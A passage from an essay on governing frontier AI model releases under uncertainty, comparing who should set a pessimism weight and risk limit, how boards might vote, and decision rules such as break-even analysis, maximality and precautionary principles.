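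The EU's code goes further by requiring a safety margin. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the margin must allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, since a model may become more capable after its assessment. It must also allow for tests that miss some of a model's capabilities and for users who get around the safeguards. Each company chooses the size of its margin, and companies often omit it when they apply their capability thresholds.

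The code lets companies express risk as a word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihoods and impacts, or a range of probabilities combined with a range of damages. So a company could report L and U under the current rules, but it can also comply with a single word.

### Candidates for the job

Developers know their own models best, because they see internal test results and can examine the training data, while outsiders may see only a finished product. This knowledge helps in setting the credible range, but it doesn't show how much weight the worst credible case deserves. Developers also gain far more from a release than most of the people it endangers. They can lose their position in the market if they delay, and Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

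If each company chooses its own weight, the least pessimistic one may decide for everyone. Suppose twelve developers can build similar models, and each independently has a 10% chance of choosing a weight low enough that it releases one. The chance that at least one developer releases a model is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Real companies watch and copy one another, so the true figure could be quite different. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its own recommendations for the industry regardless of what others do, partly because it fears that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

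Outside assessors have less to gain from a release if they are independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto negative findings. An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to choose a lenient weight. Public funding or having regulators assign auditors in rotation would weaken that incentive. Auditors also need enough access to the model, because testing only its outputs can miss risks.

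None of the twelve policies in the 2025 evaluation included a promise to let outside evaluators report without interference. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Under its current policy, reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must be approved by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. They can publish their concerns if they leave out confidential information. Anthropic has to commission a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers comment on the company's reasoning and the overall level of risk, but they don't make the decision. Their expertise also wouldn't entitle them to decide how cautious everyone else should be.

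A regulator could apply one weight to all companies. Public bodies already set risk limits in other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

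These are values of T, however. Aviation has long accident records and well-tested components, so its regulators can often manage without an explicit alpha. An AI regulator would need to set both T and alpha, using evidence that comes largely from the companies it regulates. It may also be too cautious, because people will blame it for a catastrophe caused by a model it approved but will rarely notice the benefits lost when it refuses one.

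Legislators answer directly to voters, so they have the best claim to decide how a society should treat dangers that nobody can measure. They are badly placed to judge individual models, and a number written into a statute could stay there long after the reasons for it had changed. But they could choose the body that sets alpha and require it to publish its reasons and review the number every few years.

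Unlike the other candidates, a citizens' panel could provide evidence of how cautious ordinary people want to be about a danger they share. Its members wouldn't need to estimate the risk. *Open Problems* mentions proposals for public input into how much risk is acceptable, including through panels of different stakeholders. If policymakers should respect citizens' attitudes to ambiguity, as Voorhoeve argues, such a panel would be a better source of evidence about those attitudes than experiments with small bets on coloured balls.

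A panel's result would still be imprecise. If individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.25, their average has a standard error of 0.05 for a random panel of 25 people and 0.025 for a panel of 100. Question order may matter more than sampling error, judging by its effect in Dimmock and colleagues' survey. Panel members also can't be voted out or made to answer for a bad decision. These are reasons to have a panel advise a regulator rather than set the weight alone.

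The strongest arrangement would have a regulator make the final choice under a mandate from the legislature, after advice from a citizens' panel. Developers and independent assessors would supply the evidence. No national regulator could make this work worldwide, because a model released under a lenient weight in one country can cause harm in all the others. Anthropic wants third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Common standards would bring the countries' ranges closer together, but countries would still need a separate agreement on alpha.

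### Separating the range from the weight

Under this arrangement, analysts would report L and U, and the regulator would set alpha and T. The split resembles Manski's division of labour between researchers and society. Analysts would no longer have to guess how cautious the public wants to be. A developer who objected to a refusal would know whether to challenge the evidence or the policy. It would also be easier to notice when the same caution had been counted twice.

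The weakness is that analysts who know alpha and T can work out which range would produce the verdict they want. A model passes if its upper estimate is no higher than

(T − (1 − α) × L) / α.

With a pessimism weight (alpha) of 0.6, a limit of 1% and a lower estimate of 0.1%, the risk is acceptable only if the upper estimate is no more than 1.6%. An analyst who knows this and wants the model released has a motive to dismiss an estimate of 1.8% as not credible. Keeping alpha secret would prevent this, but the public would then be unable to check the decision. It would be better to use analysts who don't work for the developer and have them fix their rule for including estimates before they collect any. The regulator should see that rule before choosing alpha, since dropping outlying estimates can change a verdict as much as a different alpha would.

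Alpha could stay the same for years, but T depends on the benefits of each release. A model that greatly speeds up vaccine research might justify a higher limit than one that writes slightly better advertisements. The regulator could set T for each type of model, and it should do so before seeing the range. Otherwise it could choose T to get the verdict it wants, as it could with alpha.

A regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each danger or to all of them together. OpenAI reviews cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control as separate categories. *Open Problems* notes that developers' policies mostly deal with individual risks and leave the overall judgment implicit. If each of four dangers has a weighted probability of 0.9% and the limit for each is 1%, all four pass. But their total could be about 3.6%, which the regulator should reject if the 1%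 limit covers catastrophe of any kind.

### When the members disagree

The regulator's decision would probably fall to a board whose members favour different weights. If they agree on the range and the limit, each member votes for release when their weight, alpha, is at or below the break-even value. Huynh and colleagues show how to use the distribution of members' weights, whatever its shape, to calculate the share of a group that will choose an option.

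Suppose five members favour weights of 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, 0.9 and 1. The range is 0.1% to 1.5% and the limit is 1%, so the break-even weight is 0.64. The three members whose weights are below 0.64 vote for release, and it passes. The median weight, 0.55, gives a q of 0.87%, which is below the limit, so it leads to the same verdict. The median weight and the majority vote always agree when the number of members is odd.

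If the board instead averages its members' values of q, the result depends on their mean weight, 0.67. The average q is then 1.04%, so the board withholds the model. The two members with very high weights would lose a vote, but averaging lets them raise q enough to change the decision.

An average reflects how strongly members feel, but it also rewards exaggeration. If the member who favours 0.4 claims to favour 0, the mean falls to 0.59, q falls to 0.93%, and the board releases the model. The same claim wouldn't affect the majority vote, because that member was already voting for release.

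The number of votes required to approve a release effectively sets the board's alpha. If approval takes four votes out of five, the member with a weight of 0.9 decides. If it takes all five, the member with a weight of 1 decides, and the board follows maximin. If any one member could approve a release, the board would act on a weight of 0.4, much as an industry of separate developers may follow its least pessimistic company. A legislature that requires a supermajority for approval therefore makes the board more pessimistic, even if it doesn't intend to.

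Majority voting also works when there are more than two options. Suppose two versions of the model have the same benefits, but one has a risk range of 0.5% to 0.8% and the other 0.1% to 1.5%. Members with a weight above about 0.36 prefer the first, and those below it prefer the second. For any two options, preferences switch at most once as the weight rises, so the median member is always on the winning side. The board's majorities therefore can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

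All this depends on the board members sharing a range. Suppose one member has an alpha of 0.8 and a range of 0% to 20%, and another has an alpha of 0.4 and a range of 0% to 2%. The first treats the risk as 16% and the second as 0.8%. The board could combine their views in several ways.

| Method | Weighted probability |
|---|---|
| Calculate each member's q, then average | 8.4% |
| Average the weights and the ranges, then calculate q | 6.6% |
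| Average the weights and use the wider range | 12% |
| Average the weights and use the narrower range | 1.2% |

With a limit of 7%, the model fails under the first and third methods and passes under the other two. The first two methods give different results because the more pessimistic member also has the wider range. In general, the average of the members' q values equals the result from averaging the parts plus the covariance between weight and width, which is 1.8 percentage points here. If the members exchanged weights but kept their ranges, the average q would fall to 4.8%, while averaging the parts would still give 6.6%. The member with an alpha of 0.8 would then vote for release and the member with 0.4 would vote against it, so the median weight would no longer predict the vote.

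A board that averages its members' alphas and ranges separately can even reject a release that every member would approve. Agencies A and B, from the earlier example, both treat the risk as 15%. A uses an alpha of 1 and a range of 5% to 15%, while B uses an alpha of 0.75 and a range of 0% to 20%. Averaging these gives an alpha of 0.875 and a range of 2.5% to 17.5%, which puts the risk at 15.6%. If the limit were 15.3%, both agencies would approve the release, but a board using the averages would reject it.

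Averaging the members' own q values never gives a result above a limit that all of them meet. But it lets a member's unusual reading of the evidence affect the result along with their attitude to ambiguity, which defeats the purpose of having analysts supply the range. A board can avoid the conflict by adopting the analysts' range first and then asking each member how to weight it. Members should give a new answer instead of reusing an old alpha, since a weight formed with a different range in mind may not express the same degree of caution.

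## Can a decision be reached without fixing one value?

A board whose members favour different pessimism weights may not need to agree on one. It could ask members only whether their preferred weight is above the break-even weight, or act only when every weight in a range leads to the same decision. It could also drop weights and prefer an option only if it does better under every credible probability. Each method settles some release decisions without anyone naming a value of alpha. In the remaining cases, someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and the rule they use is usually equivalent to choosing a weight.

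### Comparing caution with the break-even weight

For the credible range of 0.1% to 1.5% and the limit of 1%, the break-even weight is 0.64. Analysts can report that figure, and the regulator then only has to say whether the worst case deserves more weight than that. Someone who isn't used to thinking in weights can answer the equivalent question of whether a risk somewhere between 0.1% and 1.5% is worse than a known risk of 1%. Anyone who says yes has an alpha above 0.64 and should withhold the model.

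Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for bounded uncertainty, where regulators know the ends of a range but can't assign probabilities within it. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. It should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. In another, a new technology costs $500 million and its benefits run from $600 million to $500 billion, so a ban would be a mistake.

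Alpha makes no difference in either example because the cost lies outside the range of benefits. If the cybersecurity regulation cost $1 billion, the break-even weight would be (5 − 1) / (5 − 0.15), or about 0.82. Average weights in experiments mostly fall between 0.51 and 0.61, so few people would be pessimistic enough to reject the regulation. A break-even weight of 0.55 would be much less useful because it falls within that range.

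Sunstein thinks the method fails when the uncertainty has no real bounds. He imagines a technology whose costs could be anything from zero to $900 billion or far more, up to human extinction, and whose benefits could be anything from zero to $900 billion or perhaps $2 trillion. An analyst can still calculate a break-even weight, which is 0.69 if the worst case is a net loss of $900 billion and the best a net gain of $2 trillion. But if the worst loss is $9 trillion, the weight drops to 0.18. The answer then depends more on the bounds the analyst chooses than on how cautious the regulator is.

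A regulator who sees the break-even weight first could still choose a pessimism weight, alpha, that gives the verdict they want, but a public record of their decisions makes this harder. If they approve a model with a break-even weight of 0.4, their alpha must be at most 0.4, so they can't consistently refuse a model with a break-even weight of 0.7. Enough consistent decisions would confine alpha to a narrow interval, which would come close to fixing a value by precedent.

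### A band of weights

A board could instead agree in advance on a band of reasonable weights, such as 0.5 to 0.7, and act only when every weight in the band leads to the same verdict. Since q rises with alpha, the board needs to check only the two ends. For the range of 0.1% to 1.5%, q is 0.8% at an alpha of 0.5 and 1.08% at 0.7.

| Risk limit | At alpha 0.5 | At alpha 0.7 | Verdict of the band |
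|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | release | release | accept |
| 1% | release | withhold | undecided |
| 0.7% | withhold | withhold | reject |

Wide disagreement among experts doesn't necessarily stop such a board from deciding. The skeptics and the concerned forecasters give a range of 0.1% to 25%, which puts q between 12.6% and 17.5%, so the board would reject the release under a limit of 1%, 5% or 10%.

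A single person may also have a band. Hope, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *What If We Only Know Hurwicz's Optimism-Pessimism Parameter with Interval Uncertainty?*, note that the same person's decisions often fit somewhat different weights in different situations. They propose a way to reduce the band to one value. Their parameter is the weight on the best case, so a pessimism band of 0.5 to 0.7 is a band of 0.3 to 0.5 for them. Applied to the release, the method works like this:

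1. Apply both ends of the band to the range of 0.1% to 1.5%. The result is a narrower range, 0.8% to 1.08%.
2. Treat that as the new range and apply the band again, which gives 0.94% to 0.996%.
3. Keep going. Each round leaves a fifth of the previous width, and the ranges close in on 0.975%.

A single alpha of 0.625 gives the same figure, so the undecided release passes the 1% limit by a small margin. In general, the equivalent weight is

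lowest weight / (1 − (highest weight − lowest weight)).

This person always puts at least 0.5 of the weight on the worst case and at least 0.3 on the best. The formula divides the undecided 0.2 in the same proportion, so the result is higher than the midpoint of 0.6.

The formula gives an alpha of 1 for a band from 0.5 to 1, because no weight is committed to the best case. A board that widened its band to include one follower of maximin would therefore end up following maximin. For the full band from 0 to 1, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, because the range never narrows. The method therefore helps only people who have already ruled out both extremes. It also suits one person who is unsure of their own attitude better than a board whose members are each sure of different weights, because the members' disagreement isn't a further ambiguity about the model.

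### How a default brings the weight back

At the 1% limit, the board with a band of pessimism weights from 0.5 to 0.7 is undecided, but the developer still needs an answer. A default rule provides one, but it makes the decision depend on a single weight. If the board withholds unless every weight in the band favours release, it always reaches the same verdict as a regulator with a fixed alpha of 0.7. If it releases unless every weight favours withholding, it reaches the same verdict as a regulator with a fixed alpha of 0.5.

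| Band | Withhold unless all agree to release | Release unless all object |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | alpha = 0.7 | alpha = 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | alpha = 1 | alpha = 0 |

When the band covers every possible value of alpha, withholding approval by default is equivalent to maximin, as under the caution axiom that Frick and colleagues discuss. A dispute about whether developers must prove safety or regulators must prove danger is therefore partly a dispute about alpha, even if neither side mentions a weight.

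Other ways of handling undecided cases also amount to acting on one value. Tossing a coin is equivalent to picking 0.5 or 0.7 at random. Asking for more evidence means withholding release in the meantime, so the board acts on 0.7 until the evidence arrives. The delay can still be worthwhile. If new tests cut the upper estimate from 1.5% to 1.3%, q at 0.7 falls to 0.94%, and every weight in the band leads to release.

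However, a permanent default can prevent that evidence from arriving. *The Learning Trap*, an essay about simulated agents that can't rank their options, compares an agent that picks freely among them with one that always falls back on a default. The first agent learns from acting, and the number of options it can't rank falls from eleven to one. The second never learns, so it stays undecided. A regulator who withheld every doubtful model would likewise lose the evidence that comes from use. But a regulator can also learn from tests and restricted trials, and releasing a model to learn about it isn't worth the risk if the release might cause a catastrophe.

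### Requiring every credible probability to agree

The maximality rule uses no pessimism weight. Mogensen (2019) explains in *Maximal cluelessness* that, under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every credible probability distribution. You may choose any option that no alternative beats in this way. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes the same comparison as a unanimity rule, because all the experts must agree. In a simple release decision, maximality requires release if the limit is above the credible range and withholding if the limit is below it. If the limit falls inside the range, either choice is permissible.

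Mogensen takes the rule seriously mainly because it doesn't produce a preference where the evidence supports none. Maximin does produce a verdict, but Mogensen thinks rationality surely doesn't require such extreme pessimism, though it may permit it.

An example about pausing AI development shows how little the rule can settle. It comes from an online debate among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) ran from 17 to 23 August and invited critiques of Anthony DiGiovanni's series of posts defending a version of maximality. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, count 76 entries in the essay competition.

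In one entry, a hypothetical person puts the chance that an AI pause would reduce existential risk at 0.45 to 0.65, and can support a pause, oppose it or do nothing. Suppose that supporting a pause is worth 1 if the pause reduces the risk and −1 if it doesn't, and that opposing it has the reverse values.

| Option | Expected value if the chance is 0.45 | Expected value if the chance is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
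| Support | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Oppose | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Maximality permits all three options, because no option beats another in both columns. Yet supporting the pause beats opposing it at every alpha from 0 to 1, because it has both the better worst case (−0.1 against −0.3) and the better best case (0.3 against 0.1). Bardier and colleagues prove more generally that, if people share a set of distributions, a rule that compares worst cases with worst cases and best cases with best cases agrees with every ranking that unanimity produces and also ranks some pairs that unanimity leaves unranked.

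The decision can be reached without fixing one value, because supporting the pause is the best option for any pessimism weight (alpha) from 0.5 to 0.7. In that range, supporting the pause scores between 0.02 and 0.1, doing nothing scores 0, and opposing the pause scores between −0.18 and −0.1. This result depends on excluding very cautious weights, because doing nothing scores higher than supporting the pause when alpha is above 0.75.

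### Does maximality permit almost anything?

The essay argues that the rule permits options too easily. An option needs only one credible scenario in which it does better than each alternative, and the essay compares searching for such scenarios to motivated reasoning. The rule also gives the same verdict here as exactly even odds would, although three-quarters of the range from 0.45 to 0.65 lies above one half.

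Mogensen shows how far the permission extends with a choice between two charities. One distributes bed nets against malaria and can save a young child's life for about $4,500. The other grants wishes to seriously ill children for an average of $7,500 each. Most of the expected value of either donation lies in its long-run effects, including tiny changes in the risk of human extinction, and nobody can estimate these well. It is therefore likely that granting wishes has the higher expected value under at least one credible probability distribution, in which case maximality permits even a perfectly impartial donor to choose it. Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual conclusions of effective altruists, but doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

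DiGiovanni accepts this lack of guidance. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, he argues that we can only ask whether one strategy does better under every distribution, because averaging the distributions would hide that we can't say how much each one should count. He attributes the indecision to trying to weigh all of an action's consequences for everyone, not to the rule. Release decisions usually have a narrower scope, so maximality might settle more of them than it does choices between charities. But it gives the regulator no guidance whenever the limit lies inside the credible range.

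The rule is also very sensitive to the ends of the range. If the lowest credible chance that a pause helps were 0.51 instead of 0.45, maximality would require supporting the pause. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends are vague. Another competition entry suggests ignoring a small margin at each end, so that one borderline distribution can't block an otherwise unanimous verdict, but its author admits there is no principled way to decide how much to trim.

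In the discussion of Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a critic argues that if the foundations are vague, it is better to use a rule whose output changes gradually with them. Alpha-maxmin is such a rule. At an alpha of 0.6, raising the lower estimate from 0.45 to 0.51 raises the score for supporting the pause from 0.06 to 0.13. The verdict still flips at some point, but only where the score is close to zero and a mistake matters little by the rule's own measure.

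A commenter on *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* would weigh the ends of a 10% to 40% forecast equally and use 25%. The reply is that this is an objection to probability ranges in general rather than to maximality. The reply has a point for decisions that depend on a single event, because an alpha of 0.5 then gives the same verdicts as a precise probability at the middle of the range.

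When there are several options, maximality can permit one that isn't best under any credible probability. Suppose that, depending on the probability of catastrophe, full release is worth between −0.5 and 0.9 and a restricted release between −0.2 and 0.3, while withholding is worth 0. At every credible probability, either full release or withholding beats the restricted release, but neither beats it at all of them, so maximality permits it. A stricter rule, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, permits only options that are best under at least one credible probability.

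One drawback of the stricter rule is that it forbids the usual preference for known odds in Ellsberg's urns, because no single probability fits that pattern of choices. It may also be too easy for an option to satisfy. One of the judges quoted in *Results* points out that staying at a relatively responsible AI lab could be the best choice under one distribution and terrible under another, under which it would be better to leave and push for a pause.

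The other problem arises when decisions come one after another. Mogensen illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. A second bet pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both bets guarantees a $5 gain. But if credible probabilities for the claim range from below 40% to above 60%, maximality permits refusing each bet, so a person can pass up the $5 without breaking the rule. A regulator who judged each undecided case separately could similarly reject two measures that together would be sure to help.

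### Precaution when options can't be ranked

Supporters of the precautionary principle have their own reason to accept that some options can't be ranked. In 2006 Martin Peterson showed that several formal versions of the principle contradict other plausible conditions on choice. His proofs assumed that people can rank every pair of options, and critics replied that precaution matters most when people can't. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) proves similar results without that assumption, requiring only that a person facing a set of options finds at least one of them acceptable.

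One result concerns a principle that rules out whichever option is more likely to lead to catastrophe, and rules out neither if they are equally likely to. Suppose that two releases each have a 1% chance of catastrophe:

- Release A has a 0.9% chance of killing a million people and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction.
- Release B has a 0.1% chance of killing a million people and a 0.9% chance of causing extinction.

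The principle leaves both options acceptable. But if all else is equal, only the option that makes the worse outcome less likely should be acceptable, so B should be unacceptable. A defender of precaution could avoid this objection by using severity to break ties, and Stewart acknowledges that some might.

Stewart's other result uses a weaker principle, which rules out an option only if it is sufficiently more likely than its rival to cause an equally bad catastrophe and neither chance is negligible. This principle contradicts the claim that, in at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, the much riskier option is acceptable, perhaps because it offers a far better chance of some great benefit.

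The contradiction follows almost immediately, but it shows that supporters of the principle must deny that any benefit could justify such an increase in the chance of catastrophe. Calling the options incomparable doesn't help them. Under maximality it weakens their position, because an option that can't be ranked below its rival is permissible. Rules with a pessimism weight also allow the trade-off, because even at an alpha of 1, a large enough benefit raises the risk limit above the top of the range.

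Stewart suggests combining trade-offs with precaution in two steps. The first keeps only the options that are best under at least one credible probability, as in the liberal rule. The second chooses the remaining option with the best worst case. With a range of 0.1% to 1.5% and a limit of 1%, release is best at the bottom of the range and withholding is best at the top, so both pass the first step. The worst case for release is −0.5 and for withholding it is 0, so the model stays unreleased. The same happens whenever the limit falls inside the range. In a choice between releasing and withholding, Stewart's rule therefore gives the same result as an alpha of 1.

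Stewart's rule can differ from maximin when there are more than two options. Suppose a regulator can fund a defence against one of two kinds of attack. Either defence gains 10 if the attack is the kind it protects against and loses 10 if it is the other kind. A third option loses 1 whatever happens. If nobody has any idea which attack is coming, maximin picks the third option. But whatever the probabilities are, at least one of the defences has an expected value of at least 0, so Stewart's first step removes the third option. The two defences have equally bad worst cases, so the rule allows either.
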